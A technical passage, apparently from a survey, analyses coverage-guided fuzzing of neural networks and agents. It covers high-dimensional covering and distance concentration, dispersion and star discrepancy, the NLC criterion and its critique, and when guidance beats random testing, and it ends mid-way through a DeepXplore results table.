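The lower bound holds because a ball of radius ε has εᵈ times the volume of the unit ball. The upper bound comes from placing as many points as possible in the unit ball, all at least ε apart. Every other point in the ball is within ε of one of them, since otherwise it could be added, so balls of radius ε around the points cover the unit ball. Balls of half that radius do not overlap and all fit inside a ball of radius 1 + ε/2, which limits how many there can be. *A First Course in Sparse Optimization* (2026) gives this proof. With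 ε = 0.1 and d = 15, the covering number is between 10¹⁵ and about 7 × 10¹⁹.

The TensorFuzz corpus is such a set, since the fuzzer stores a vector only if it is farther than L from all the others. If the corpus were full, meaning that no reachable vector could be added, every reachable vector would lie within L of a stored one. That would be a strong guarantee, but if a classifier's ten logits can fall anywhere in a ball of radius 10L, a full corpus holds between 10¹⁰ and 1.7 × 10¹³ vectors.

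A tester who wants a guarantee of finding a small failure region faces a problem similar to one in robot motion planning. *Sample Complexity of Probabilistic Roadmaps via ε-nets* (Tsao, Solovey and Pavone, 2019) studies planners that sample robot positions and connect neighbouring ones into routes. It bounds the number of samples needed to guarantee finding a route whenever one exists with a given clearance from obstacles. In a five-dimensional space one unit wide, guaranteeing a route through a maze with paths 0.01 wide (a clearance of 0.005) takes at least 9.2 billion samples, wherever the planner puts them. With a clearance of 0.1, the lower bound falls to 570. These bounds are for the worst possible maze, and a planner may find a route through a particular maze with fewer samples.

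### Why a fixed distance stops discriminating

High dimensions also change how distances behave. Lopez Fune (2026), in *High-Dimensional Concentration and Retrieval Instability in Embedding Spaces*, derives the effect from the fact that the squared distance between two random points is a sum with one term per dimension. If the terms are independent, with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the average distance grows as √(dμ) while the standard deviation of the distance settles near σ/(2√μ). Dividing one by the other gives

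relative spread ≈ (σ / 2μ) / √d

For two uniform random points in a unit cube, the squared difference in each coordinate has mean μ = 1/6 and variance σ² = 7/180. In d dimensions, the standard deviation of the distance between the points is therefore about 0.59/√d times the mean distance. This ratio is 15% in 15 dimensions and under 2% in 1,000, where almost all pairs of points are nearly the same distance apart.

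Nearest neighbours in high-dimensional spaces are not much closer than average pairs. In *Lower Bounds on Performance of Metric Tree Indexing Schemes*, Pestov (2008) drew 10,000 random points in a 50-dimensional cube. The median distance from a new point to its nearest neighbour was 1.97, while the average distance between pairs was 2.87.

A fuzzer with a fixed novelty radius therefore has little room for error. Suppose it has stored 10,000 random points and now tests new random points against them. The table gives approximate radii at which 99% and 1% of the new points would count as new, using a normal approximation for the two larger spaces:

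| Dimensions | Radius for 99% new | Radius for 1% new | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.0006 | 0.012 | 21 |
| 50 | 1.7 | 2.1 | 1.2 |
| 1,000 | 11.8 | 12.1 | 1.03 |

In two dimensions, a tester can set the radius several times too large or too small and still get a useful filter. In 1,000 dimensions, a 3% change in the radius is enough to switch the fuzzer between keeping nearly every input and keeping almost none.

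Random mutation has the same problem when distance is measured on raw inputs. Adding white noise with standard deviation s to each of an image's d pixels moves the image by about s√d. The relative spread of this distance is only 1/√(2d), or 2.5% for the 784 pixels of an MNIST digit, so all mutants at one noise level lie almost equally far from their parent.

Activations are not independent, so the table overstates the problem, but in practice the radius is still hard to set. Yuan, Pang and Wang (2021), in *Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing*, tried the TensorFuzz rule on a ResNet image classifier. A radius of 10 suited the version trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. For the version trained on ImageNet, every input counted as new at that radius, so they multiplied the radius by 100. In fuzzing runs of up to 10,000 rounds, the rule then kept 52 mutants for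 CIFAR-10 and 10,000 for ImageNet. Some of this difference must come from the scale of the activations rather than concentration.

Even when distances concentrate, the small differences between them can still carry information. *The Curse Revisited* (2021) analyses noisy high-dimensional data in which the distances to the nearest and farthest points become nearly equal in relative terms, and finds cases where a point's nearest neighbour is still very likely the correct one. A fuzzer that ranks candidates by novelty could use these small differences, whereas one that compares each distance with a fixed L can easily lose them.

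### Dispersion and star discrepancy

Two established measures of how well points fill a space need neither cells nor a novelty radius. Dispersion is the distance from the worst-covered point of the space S to its nearest test:

disp(T) = max over s in S of (min over t in T of ‖s − t‖)

If a test set's dispersion is 0.1, every failure region that contains a ball of radius greater than 0.1 contains at least one test. But reaching a dispersion of ε takes as many tests as the covering number at ε, and finding the largest hole among many tests is also difficult. Dispersion is a poor guide for a fuzzer too, because a new test changes it only by landing in the largest hole.

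Star discrepancy measures evenness instead. For each box that has one corner at the origin, compare the share of tests inside the box with the box's volume, and take the largest difference:

D*(T) = max over boxes |share of tests in the box − volume of the box|

On a line from 0 to 1, tests at 0.25 and 0.75 have a star discrepancy of 0.25. Their dispersion is also 0.25.

The number of test points needed to reach a given star discrepancy grows linearly with dimension, not exponentially. *The star discrepancy of a union* (2025) credits this result to Heinrich, Novak, Wasilkowski and Woźniakowski. In d dimensions, a discrepancy of ε requires on the order of d/ε² points. The proof is probabilistic, as *Bounded independence for the inverse star discrepancy* (2026) explains, and uniform random points achieve this order with positive probability. Nobody has yet found an explicit construction that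 matches it, so random testing is hard to beat by this measure in high dimensions.

The number is small because low star discrepancy is a weak requirement. In 15 dimensions, the box in which every variable is below 0.85 has a volume of 0.087, so a test set with a star discrepancy of 0.1 could have no tests in that box. Low discrepancy helps estimate averages, such as an overall failure rate, but it does not guarantee that a test will land in a small failure region.

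For a fixed dimension d and a very large number of points N, carefully constructed point sets have lower discrepancy than random ones. Their discrepancy falls roughly as (log N)ᵈ⁻¹/N, and mathematicians long conjectured that no construction could improve on the exponent d − 1. *Low Moments, Small Balls and Star Discrepancy* (2026) disproved this for every dimension from three up, reducing the exponent by 1/16. The improvement makes no practical difference to a tester with 15 variables. Ignoring unknown constants, the original formula gives about 9 billion for a million tests, although discrepancy cannot exceed 1.

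Star discrepancy is also hard to compute. According to the survey *Calculation of Discrepancy Measures and Applications* (Doerr, Gnewuch and Wahlström, 2014), the best exact algorithm takes on the order of n^(1 + d/2) steps, which is about 10²⁵ for 1,000 tests in 15 dimensions. *Hardness of discrepancy computation and epsilon-net verification in high dimension* (2011) reports that every known method of approximating it to within even a constant factor also takes time exponential in d. Faster heuristics exist, but the one described in *Heuristic Approaches to Obtain Low-Discrepancy Point Sets via Subset Selection* (2023) can only return a lower bound, so a tester who relies on it may believe that the tests are more evenly spread than they are.

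The L₂ star discrepancy, which takes less computation, averages the squared differences over all boxes instead of taking the largest difference, and then takes the square root. Doerr and colleagues give a formula that needs about d × n² operations, or 15 million for the same 1,000 tests. In high dimensions, however, this average can favor badly spread tests, because most boxes have almost no volume and so should contain almost no tests. If 100 copies of one test are placed in the corner where all 15 variables are close to 1, nearly every box is empty, and the L₂ discrepancy is 0.00026. For 100 uniform random tests it is typically about 0.00055, which is a worse score. Versions that also measure discrepancy in each smaller set of variables correct this, since the copies are obviously uneven in any single variable. Some simulator studies avoid most of these difficulties by applying discrepancy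 to only a few variables.

### Whether realistic states occupy a smaller surface

The calculations so far assume that the whole cube is worth covering, but most points in it are impossible or meaningless. Random pixels almost never look like a digit, and a robot cannot combine arbitrary joint angles with arbitrary speeds. The states that matter may lie near a surface with far fewer dimensions.

The geometry supports this reply. *Adversarial Manifold Estimation* (2020) bounds the covering numbers of surfaces that neither bend too sharply nor come too close to themselves. The bounds depend on the surface's own dimension and volume, not on the dimension of the surrounding space. If handwritten digits varied only in slant, thickness and size, ten steps of each would give about 1,000 cells, whether an image had 784 pixels or a million. *Breaking the curse of dimensionality with Isolation Kernel*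 (2021) notes that many high-dimensional datasets used in practice have a low intrinsic dimension, which weakens distance concentration. Pestov also concedes that random samples from a high-dimensional distribution are probably a poor model of real data.

Similarly, if an agent's policy and simulator are deterministic, the state after a given number of steps depends only on the initial state. MountainCar runs differ only in their starting position, so if the dynamics are smooth, the states they reach at any one step form at most a curve.

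To use such a surface, though, a tester has to know several things about it:

- Its dimension. A surface with ten dimensions still has about 10¹⁰ cells at ten steps per dimension.
- Its location. An autoencoder can learn an approximate surface from training data, but the result describes the data that somebody already collected, and failures may lie where that data is missing.
- How to move along it. White noise on 784 pixels pushes equally in all directions. If the surface has three dimensions, only 3/784, or 0.4%, of the expected squared change lies along it, and the rest moves the image off it.
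- How much the network or simulator stretches it. If a small change in the input can become a change K times as large in the activations, covering the activations at a given resolution can take up to Kᵏ times as many tests, where k is the surface's dimension. With K = 100 and k = 3, that is a factor of a million.

Stretching is a particular problem for agents. If a robot's foot barely clears an obstacle in one run and catches it in another, almost identical starting states lead to very different trajectories, and there may be no finite K. Randomness in the environment adds dimensions, and retraining the policy changes which states are reachable.

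An engineer who understands a task can divide it into stages that each involve fewer dimensions. Tsao and colleagues give the example of a robot that drives up to an object with its arms fixed, then moves one arm, then closes its fingers. Each stage uses only some of the joints, so a planner can sample a smaller space for each. Image classification rarely has such a clear decomposition.

### Properties a coverage score should have

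Even where a space is small enough to cover, a score can behave badly. Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"*, argue that any coverage criterion f should have three properties:

- Monotonicity: if test set X is contained in test set Y, then f(X) ≤ f(Y). Adding a test never undoes what earlier tests covered.
- Order independence: running the same tests in a different order gives the same score.
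- A known maximum: the tester can tell how much remains and set a stopping point.

Criteria that count targets, such as neuron coverage and grid-cell coverage, automatically have all three properties, because a target stays covered once a test reaches it, the order of the tests does not matter, and the total number of targets is known.

The TensorFuzz corpus lacks at least the first two. In the three-neuron example with L = 0.7, the corpus ends with two vectors if x₁ runs first, but with three if x₂ runs first or if the tester leaves out x₁. This matters little during a fuzzing run, but it makes corpus size an unreliable score for comparing test sets.

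Star discrepancy is not monotone either. Repeating the test at 0.75 in the one-dimensional example adds no new point, so dispersion stays at 0.25, but star discrepancy rises from 0.25 to 0.42.

### NLC, a score without thresholds

NeuraL Coverage (NLC), which Yuan and colleagues presented at the software engineering conference ICSE in 2023, takes the opposite approach to counting targets. They argue that a single neuron is the wrong unit, because the neurons in a layer work together and their outputs vary continuously. They set out eight requirements for a criterion:

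1. It describes each neuron's continuous output precisely.
2. It captures correlations between neurons.
3. It reflects how a layer's outputs are distributed.
4. It responds to how dense that distribution is in different regions.
5. It can use knowledge from the training data.
6. It runs as matrix operations, which modern hardware performs quickly.
7. It updates cheaply when a new test arrives.
8. It has no settings for the tester to choose.

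Yuan and colleagues found that existing implementations spent over 80% of testing time computing coverage, and that rewriting the computations as matrix operations made them more than 100 times faster.

NLC is based on covariance, which measures how far two neurons' outputs vary together. A neuron's covariance with itself is its variance, the average squared distance from its mean. For a layer with m neurons, NLC adds up the absolute values of all the covariances and divides by m²:

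NLC(layer) = (1/m²) × Σᵢ Σⱼ |cov(i, j)|

The network's score is the sum of its layers' scores. In the three-neuron example, the four tests give 0.069 for the layer with A and B and 0.163 for the layer with C, for a total of 0.232.

Without x₂, the near copy of x₁, the total would be 0.293. Adding x₂ lowers the score because it lies near the middle of the other tests and reduces the average spread. Kim, Humbatova and colleagues give a simpler example with one neuron, where activations of +10 and −10 have a variance of 100. Adding +5 and −5 lowers the variance to 62.5, although the larger set is no worse and may include interesting boundary cases.

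Yuan and colleagues anticipated this and update the score only when a new test raises it. The score therefore never falls during a run, but it depends on the order in which tests arrive. For example, if +10 and −10 arrive first, the score is 100 and the fuzzer ignores +5 and −5. If +5 and −5 arrive first, the score starts at 25 and rises to only 62.5 after +10 and −10.

To measure the effect on real networks, Kim, Humbatova and colleagues shuffled the test images 20 times for each of three classifiers. The lowest NLC score was 0.84% to 4.22% below the highest on CIFAR-10, and 7.46% to 10.42% below it on ImageNet. Typical variation was smaller, with a standard deviation of about 1% or less on CIFAR-10. Image order does affect NLC, but a tester could still use it to tell apart test sets whose scores differ by a factor of two.

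The update rule also means that, after n tests, a new test raises a neuron's variance only if the square of its distance from the mean exceeds (n + 1)/n times the current variance. The test must therefore lie more than about one standard deviation from the mean. After tests at +10 and −10, a test at 0 does not count, even if no other test has come near 0. NLC increases when tests spread out, but not when they fill gaps in the middle. This is odd for a coverage measure, though it may suit a search for unusual behaviour.

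### What the single number leaves out

NLC has no maximum and doesn't require the tester to choose a threshold, but its value depends on the scale of the activations. If a tester rescales a ReLU layer so that its activations become ten times larger without changing any of the model's answers, that layer's NLC becomes 100 times larger.

They matter most when NLC adds the layers together. Kim, Humbatova and colleagues found that the last layer accounted for over 89% of the total in every case they examined, so the score reflects almost nothing about the rest of the network. Differences in activation ranges are one likely cause. Dividing by m² also favours small layers, since a layer of m uncorrelated neurons, each with a variance of 1, scores only 1/m. The critics recommend reporting each layer separately or normalising the layers before adding them. They acknowledge that some testers would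 choose the last layer anyway, because deeper layers tend to represent more meaningful features.

The sum also discards information within a layer. The critics compare two covariance matrices for three neurons:

```
4 1 0        4 0 2
1 4 1        0 4 0
0 1 4        2 0 4
```

In the left matrix, neuron 1 varies with neuron 2, and neuron 2 varies with neuron 3. In the right matrix, neurons 1 and 3 vary together, and neuron 2 is independent of both. The absolute values of the entries in each matrix add up to 16, so both layers have an NLC of 16/9 ≈ 1.78.

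Kim, Humbatova and colleagues propose using the determinant of the matrix instead. The determinant is the product of the variances along the distribution's main axes, and its square root is proportional to the volume the distribution fills. The determinant is 56 for the left matrix and 48 for the right, so it distinguishes the two.

The determinant takes more computation, and the critics admit that it would not fix monotonicity or supply a maximum. It also has the practical flaw of being zero if any neuron's output never changes, or if a layer has at least as many neurons as there are tests. A layer of 1,000 neurons would therefore score zero for the first 1,000 tests, however varied they were.

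### Disputed evidence for NLC

Yuan and colleagues supported NLC with experiments in which they decided beforehand which test set should score higher. In one, they compared the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images with 10,000 noisy copies of just 100 of those images. For their ResNet, NLC was 1.03 for the originals and 0.05 for the copies. k-multisection coverage with k = 100 was higher for the copies, at 27% compared with 8.5% for the originals.

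Ranking copies above originals looks like a serious mistake, but the critics object that images that look alike to a person can produce different activations in a network. The critics compared average activation histograms and found that noisy copies of 100 randomly chosen images stayed very close to the full test set, whereas copies of images from a single cluster were far from it. This is a good reason to avoid a fixed ranking, but it is weak evidence that the copies are equally diverse, because a small sample can match an average while missing most of the individual cases.

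In another experiment, Yuan and colleagues used adversarial perturbations, small changes that an algorithm designs to mislead a network. They applied them to 1,000 test images but kept only changes that didn't alter the network's predictions. They expected the perturbed images to have lower coverage than the full test set, since there were a tenth as many and they caused no new errors. Of the criteria they compared, only NLC ranked the two sets this way for every network and attack.

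Kim, Humbatova and colleagues used seeded faults to test the assumption behind that ranking. They made 101 faulty versions of a CIFAR-10 network using a tool that imitates developers' mistakes. The ordinary test images detected 44 of them and the perturbed images detected 46. The difference is too small to show that the perturbed images are better, but it undermines the claim that they must be worse. The critics suggest that the perturbations push images closer to the boundary between two answers, where a fault is more likely to change the network's answer.

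They raise no such objection to using NLC to guide a search. They call the fuzzing experiment properly designed and agree that NLC could be useful to a tool that only has to maximise a number. In that experiment, Yuan and colleagues ran a fuzzer for up to 10,000 rounds or six hours. For the CIFAR-10 ResNet, 8,716 of the 10,000 mutants it kept under NLC guidance caused errors, compared with 4,730 of 10,000 under random mutation. For ImageNet, the figures were 9,975 and 6,448.

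However, it is hard to say how much NLC itself contributed, because the random baseline skipped both the coverage check and the check that rejected mutants that changed the image too much. The two fuzzers also ran for the same number of rounds, but the guided fuzzer could try up to 50 mutants per round before keeping one, while the random baseline kept the first.

### The trade-off between thresholds and formal properties

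Dividing a space into targets gives a score that is easy to interpret, but the tester must choose where to divide it, and in many dimensions there are too many targets to manage. Working directly with continuous values avoids that choice but can cause other problems, as NLC shows.

| Measure | Can a larger test set score worse? | Does order matter? | Known best value? | What the tester must supply |
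|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid cells | No | No | Yes | Ranges and interval widths |
| TensorFuzz corpus size | Yes | Yes | No | Distance L |
| NLC, all tests at once | Yes | No | No | Nothing |
| NLC, updated only on increases | Yes | Yes | No | Nothing |
| Star discrepancy | Yes | No | Yes, 0 | The space's boundaries |
| Dispersion | No | No | Yes, 0 | The space's boundaries |

Dispersion is continuous, needs no threshold and has all three properties, so the conflict is not mathematically necessary. However, dispersion requires an exponential number of tests and is difficult to compute. Kim, Humbatova and colleagues similarly suggest that a score based on volume might be monotone and independent of order. One such score would be the volume of the smallest convex shape containing all the activations. This volume never shrinks when a test is added, but it takes a lot of computation in many dimensions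 and does not account for any gaps inside the shape.

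## When coverage guidance should beat random testing

A coverage score is useful to a fuzzer if following it leads to enough extra failures to justify the time spent computing it, even if the score has awkward mathematical properties.

### The throughput condition

Throughput is the number of tests a method runs per second. Multiplied by the share of those tests that fail, it gives the number of failures found per second. In a fixed time, a guided fuzzer therefore finds more failures than random testing only if

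guided throughput × guided failure rate > random throughput × random failure rate

Suppose random testing runs 100 tests a second and 1% of them fail, so it finds one failure a second. If computing coverage slows the guided fuzzer to 40 tests a second, more than 2.5% of its tests must fail for it to find failures faster than random testing. If 2% failed, it would find twice as many failures per test but only 0.8 failures a second.

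The relative slowdown from coverage depends on how long a test takes without it. If a test takes 10 milliseconds and coverage adds 15, the failure rate per test must rise by a factor of 2.5 to compensate. Adding the same 15 milliseconds to a ten-second driving simulation requires a factor of only 1.0015. Coverage may be fast enough for simulated agents even where it is too slow for a small classifier, although some policy fuzzers do far more work per run than this, and their overhead has to be measured. The overhead also depends on the implementation. If coverage takes up 80% of testing time, the failure rate must rise fivefold, and Yuan and colleagues measured an even larger share in existing tools. Their hundredfold speed-up would reduce that fivefold requirement to a factor of 1.04.

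The failure rate of random testing also limits how much guidance can help, because no more than 100% of tests can fail. If half of all random tests fail, a guided fuzzer running at 40% of the speed will find fewer failures even if every one of its tests fails. In the fuzzing experiment with NLC, 47% of random mutants caused errors in the CIFAR-10 classifier, so perfect guidance could have found at most 2.1 times as many errors per test. Guidance can help much more when failures are rare. In the two-character program from the beginning, the guided fuzzer needs only a 64th as many runs as random testing to find the crash, so it could run almost 64 times slower and still find it first.

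The condition is based on the number of failures, which may all have the same cause. A tester who wants different kinds of failure should count only the new kinds found per second. That rate usually falls during a run as the common kinds are found, so which method is better may depend on whether the run lasts a minute or a day.

### Partition testing

Guided tests might fail more often because they are spread over different kinds of behavior. Researchers studied this idea as partition testing long before anyone fuzzed a neural network. In partition testing, the tester divides all possible inputs into cells and runs at least one test from each.

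Take a program with 100 possible inputs, 10 of which fail, and a tester who can afford two tests. Random testing finds a failure with probability 1 − 0.9² = 19%. A partition tester with two cells runs one test from each, and the result depends on where the boundary lies:

| First cell | Second cell | Chance of finding a failure |
|---|---|---|
| 10 inputs, all failing | 90 inputs, none failing | 100% |
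| 20 inputs, 10 failing | 80 inputs, none failing | 50% |
| 50 inputs, 10 failing | 50 inputs, none failing | 20% |
| 50 inputs, 5 failing | 50 inputs, 5 failing | 19% |
| 1 input, passing | 99 inputs, 10 failing | 10% |

In the last row, the tester wastes one of the two tests on an input that always passes. The two middle rows, with equal cells, are more typical of a boundary drawn without knowing where the failures are. If the cells have failure rates a and b that average 10%, the chance of finding a failure is 0.2 − ab, which is always between 19% and 20%. Equal cells therefore never do worse than random testing, which has a 19% chance, but they improve on it by at most one percentage point. A large gain requires a small cell that is full of failures.

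Böhme and Paul (2015), in *A Probabilistic Analysis of the Efficiency of Automated Software Testing*, summarise the early research, which came to similar conclusions. Duran and Ntafos surprised their colleagues by showing that random and partition testing find very similar numbers of errors. Hamlet and Taylor repeated the experiments with other parameters, and partition testing always performed slightly better. Weyuker and Jeng found that the outcome depends on the failure rate within each cell of the partition, and that cells are best when either every input fails or none does.

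Coverage therefore helps only if some cells have higher failure rates than others. If a classifier errs about as often on images that push a certain neuron above 0.75 as on other images, making sure a test set includes both kinds won't help find more errors. A very fine grid doesn't solve this, because when nearly every test lands in its own cell, picking one test per cell amounts to random testing.

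Unlike a partition tester, a fuzzer mutates the inputs it keeps. The cell that contains "bi" has no failures, so a partition tester gains nothing from it, but the fuzzer needs it to reach the crash. A cell can thus be useful because it contains failures or because mutating its inputs can lead to them. In both cases, its boundary must be related to failure.

### What a perfect partition is worth

Finding good cells takes time. Böhme and Paul calculated how much time a tester can spend on this analysis and still beat random testing, assuming perfect cells, in which either every input reveals the same error or none does. In their model, a systematic tester visits each cell exactly once, in random order, but takes c times as long per test as a random tester, who may hit the same cell repeatedly.

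If the inputs are divided into k cells of equal size, the random tester has on average reached a share 1 − (1 − 1/k)ⁿ of the cells after n units of time, and the systematic tester has reached n/(ck). For 100 cells and c = 2, the random tester has reached 55% of the cells after 80 units and the systematic tester 40%. Both have reached 80% after 160 units. Errors follow the same pattern. If 15 of 1,000 cells contain errors, the random tester has found about eight after 800 units and the systematic tester six. Both have found about 12 after 1,600 units.

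Random testing does well at the start because almost every cell is still new. Its advantage disappears once most of its tests repeat old cells. To reach cells that hold a share x of all inputs, the systematic tester must keep c below

1 / (ex − ex²), where e ≈ 2.718

For 90% of inputs, the limit for the most favourable program is 4.1, so if a random test takes 10 milliseconds, a systematic one must take less than 41. With equal cells, the limit is −ln(1 − x)/x, which is about 2.6 at x = 0.9, so the systematic test must take less than about 26 milliseconds.

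These limits favor guidance because they assume perfect cells, and no coverage criterion for neural networks comes close to that. But they are limits on the time needed to reach most inputs, and a tester may care more about rare failures. In simulations with a few huge cells and very many tiny ones, systematic testing could be much slower and still find more errors. The model's systematic tester also picks the next cell at random, whereas a fuzzer that has found "bi" can continue from there.

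Böhme and Paul suggest starting with random testing and switching to systematic testing when the expected wait for a new cell is longer than a systematic test takes. This approach would also suit a neural network fuzzer. If all cells are equally likely to be hit and a systematic test takes as long as two random ones (c = 2), the switch comes after half the cells have been covered. In their simulations, this hybrid did about as well as the better of the two methods, or better than both.

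### Spreading tests by distance

A tester can also spread tests out without defining any cells. Chen, Leung and Mak introduced adaptive random testing to distribute tests more evenly than chance would. They reasoned that failing inputs often form regions, so an even spread should hit one sooner. In experiments on published programs, their method outperformed ordinary random testing by up to 50%.

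A common version draws a fixed number of random candidates, often ten, and runs the one whose nearest earlier test is farthest away. TensorFuzz also uses the distance to the nearest neighbour, but it compares activations after a test has run and uses the result only to determine whether to keep the input for mutation.

With ten candidates per test, n tests require about 5n² distance calculations, so the method becomes slow when failures are rare. Suppose it needs half as many tests as random testing to find a failure. If 1% of inputs fail, it needs 50 tests instead of 100 and calculates about 12,500 distances. If one input in a million fails, it needs 500,000 tests and 1.25 trillion distances, which would take about 21 minutes at a billion distances a second. Random testing would run its million tests in one second if each took a microsecond.

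Arcuri and Briand (2011), in *Adaptive random testing*, found the same problem in practice. They ran nearly ten trillion tests on 3,727 programs with deliberately introduced defects. On a small program that classifies triangles, random testing found failures within a few milliseconds, while adaptive random testing took prohibitively long. Earlier studies had missed this because they relied on simulations or on programs with unreasonably high failure rates, where a few tests are enough to find a failure. When Arcuri and Briand compared the two methods on small test sets of equal size, ignoring computing time, adaptive random testing did only slightly better.

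Bertrand Meyer, whose group builds a random testing tool called AutoTest, objects in *Testing insights* (2011) that artificial faults may not resemble programmers' real mistakes. He says he will disbelieve testing insights that rest on them until he sees evidence to the contrary. This is a fair objection to the result for equal-sized test sets, since real faults might form larger or neater failure regions. It is a weaker objection to the result on computing time, because distances take just as long to compute when the faults are real.

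A decade later, *VPP-ART* (2021) still said that selecting tests could take much longer than running them. It lists several remedies, such as comparing each candidate with only some of the earlier tests, and proposes a faster search for neighbours. For an agent in a slow simulator, selection time hardly matters, since computing thousands of distances takes far less time than one run. The remaining consideration is the advantage per test, which was small.

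### Test suites of equal size

Most evidence on coverage in ordinary software is about using it to score test suites rather than to guide test generation. *Coverage Is Not Strongly Correlated with Test Suite Effectiveness*, by Laura Inozemtseva and Reid Holmes (2014), is the study of 31,000 Java test suites mentioned earlier. They drew random subsets of the developers' own tests for five programs of 80,000 to 724,000 lines of code (1,000 suites of 3 tests, 1,000 of 10, 1,000 of 30 and so on) and measured how many seeded faults each suite detected.

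When Inozemtseva and Holmes pooled test suites of all sizes, the rank correlation between coverage and the share of faults detected was between 0.79 and 0.95 in every program. The correlation always fell when they compared only suites of the same size. For Apache POI, a library for Microsoft documents, it fell from 0.94 to between 0.46 and 0.85, depending on the size and the coverage measure. For Joda Time, a date and time library, it fell from 0.85 to nearly zero. Stricter coverage measures predicted fault detection no better than counting executed statements did.

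Some of the fall in correlation may come from the method. Any two suites of 3,000 tests drawn from Joda Time's 3,857 share at least 2,143 tests, so their coverage varies little, which can lower the measured correlation. Böhme, Szekeres and Metzman (2022), in *On the Reliability of Coverage-Based Fuzzer Benchmarking*, report that Chen, Gopinath and colleagues (2020) raised concerns about grouping suites by size and found a very strong correlation in their own experiments. The size of the effect is therefore disputed, but pooling suites of 3 tests with suites of 3,000 clearly exaggerates it.

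### Whether coverage picks the best fuzzer

Böhme, Szekeres and Metzman ran ten real fuzzers on 24 C programs, with 20 runs of 23 hours for each fuzzer on each program. They reduced the resulting 341,595 bug reports to 235 distinct real bugs. The fuzzers found no bugs in seven of the programs.

Within a program, the average correlation between branches covered and bugs found was 0.91. However, this figure comes from measurements taken throughout the runs. Both totals can only grow with time, so they will correlate strongly even if neither causes the other. Time confounds this result as suite size does in the Java study.

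Ranking the fuzzers by coverage and by bugs found is more informative. The two rankings of the ten fuzzers had an average correlation of only 0.50. Even when two fuzzers differed significantly on both measures, the one with higher coverage was worse at finding bugs, typically in 10% to 20% of programs. One reason is that reaching faulty code may not trigger the bug. Within 15 minutes, the fuzzers had covered most of the branches they would ever reach, but they kept finding bugs for hours.

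Later work suggests that this modest agreement is partly due to the bug counts. *In Bugs We Trust?* (Madadi, Lee and colleagues, 2026) repeatedly splits a set of test programs into two random halves, ranks the fuzzers on each half, and averages the correlation between the two rankings. It uses most of the 2022 data, from Google's FuzzBench platform, and new runs on Magma, a collection of programs with known bugs reinserted.

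| Ranking on one half | Ranking on the other half | FuzzBench | Magma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Coverage | 0.84 | 0.78 |
| Bugs | Bugs | 0.37 | 0.60 |
| Coverage | Bugs | 0.63 | 0.61 |

On FuzzBench, coverage was a better predictor than bug counts of which fuzzers would find the most bugs in other programs. Bugs are so rare there that luck has a large effect on the count. The correlation between bug rankings on one program and on another was just 0.07, so knowing how well a fuzzer did on a single program barely helps predict how it will do on the next. Failures are much more common in neural networks, which should make counts less noisy, but an experiment on one or two models could still be misleading.

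These results support using coverage to compare fuzzers. They are weaker evidence that coverage guidance helps find bugs, because all ten fuzzers in the 2022 study use coverage feedback. Neither study compares how many bugs the same fuzzer finds with and without that feedback.

### Programs that remember

Code coverage works less well when a program's behavior depends on what happened earlier. A network server may run the same lines for a command before and after login, yet only the second may be dangerous. *To Infinity, and Beyond (Coverage)* (Hazimeh, 2024) presents Tango, a fuzzer that infers a program's state from how it responds. Hazimeh tried Tango on targets including language parsers and video games, and it found bugs that earlier testing had missed. He estimates that fuzzers relying on code coverage alone could spend more than 80% of their time repeating work on such programs.

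Herrera (2024), in *State Space Search in Fuzzing*, describes a bug that survived for almost ten years in Mozilla's cryptography library, although fuzzers covered the vulnerable code well. In a simplified version, a function `foo` fills a 128-byte buffer and overflows it if the caller passes a larger size. The main program can call `foo` directly, with a size taken from the input, or call `bar`, which calls `foo` with a safe size. Suppose a fuzzer records which functions ran and already has an input that goes through `bar`. A direct call to `foo` with size 64 then adds no coverage, so the fuzzer discards that input, even though changing the size to 200 would cause the overflow. Testers found the real bug only with a coverage measure that also records where each call came from.

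This is the same failure as discarding "bi", and it happened in code with good coverage scores. Recording more of the state would prevent it, but Herrera notes that recording all of memory would make a fuzzer impractically slow. The throughput condition applies to ordinary programs too.

### Whether neural networks share the features that help

Coverage guidance helps with ordinary programs partly because a bug cannot appear until the faulty code runs. A fuzzer must therefore reach new code to find the bugs in it, though reaching the code isn't always enough. This reasoning doesn't carry over to neural networks. All of a network's neurons take part in every calculation, and a wrong answer usually comes from many weights together, so a network can fail without any neuron doing something new. For agents, the reasoning partly holds in the environment. A self-driving car cannot crash at a junction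 it never reaches, but a slight change in speed can make it fail in a place that testing has already covered.

Programs also break difficult conditions into separate checks, and passing each check reaches a new branch, which coverage records. An agent's task sometimes has similar stages, such as opening a door before entering a room, and coverage that records them could help a fuzzer keep inputs that get partway. A classifier has no such stages. Its activations change gradually with the image, and nothing shows which changes are progress towards an error.

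The computation needed to measure coverage depends on the system being tested. A compiler can add branch counters to a program with little overhead. A neural network already computes its activations, so the extra work is in comparing them. When an agent is tested in a slow simulator, even an elaborate comparison can add little to the total running time.

The rarity of failures may be the most important difference. Böhme and colleagues still consider coverage an excellent objective for a fuzzer, because bugs are too rare to guide the search. A program that has not crashed also gives little indication of how close it came to crashing. A classifier, however, outputs a score for each class, and a simulator can output the distance to the nearest car or the reward so far. These numbers can show that a test came close to failing, so a fuzzer for learned systems can use them directly to guide its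 search. Coverage guidance then has to beat both random testing and a search guided by near misses.

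## First experiments with coverage-guided fuzzing of neural networks

DeepXplore (2017), TensorFuzz (2018), DeepHunter (2018) and CoCoFuzzing (2021) were early tools that shaped this line of research, and all four found failures. How much of that success can be attributed to coverage depends on what the researchers compared each tool with.

### DeepXplore

DeepXplore does not mutate inputs at random. Pei and colleagues treat test generation as an optimisation problem with two goals: making several networks disagree, and activating neurons that no earlier test has activated. The tool starts from an input x that every network assigns to the same class c. It picks one network, j, and changes the input in small steps that increase

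(sum of F_k(x)[c] over all networks k except j) − λ₁ × F_j(x)[c] + λ₂ × f_n(x)

F_k(x)[c] is the score that network k gives to class c, and f_n(x) is the output of a randomly chosen neuron n that is still uncovered. The first two terms lower network j's score for c while keeping the other networks' scores for c high, which leads directly towards a disagreement. The last term rewards coverage, and the tester sets its weight, λ₂. The functions are all differentiable, so the tool can calculate the gradient, the direction of change in the input that raises the total fastest. It follows the gradient until the networks disagree.

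With 2,000 seeds for each of fifteen networks, DeepXplore found between 789 and 2,000 disagreements per network, at an average of about one a second on a laptop. To isolate the coverage term, Pei and colleagues ran the tool three times on 2,000 handwritten digits with λ₂ = 1 and three times with λ₂ = 0:

| Run | Disagreements, without / with coverage term | Neuron coverage, without / with | Average distance from seed, without / with |
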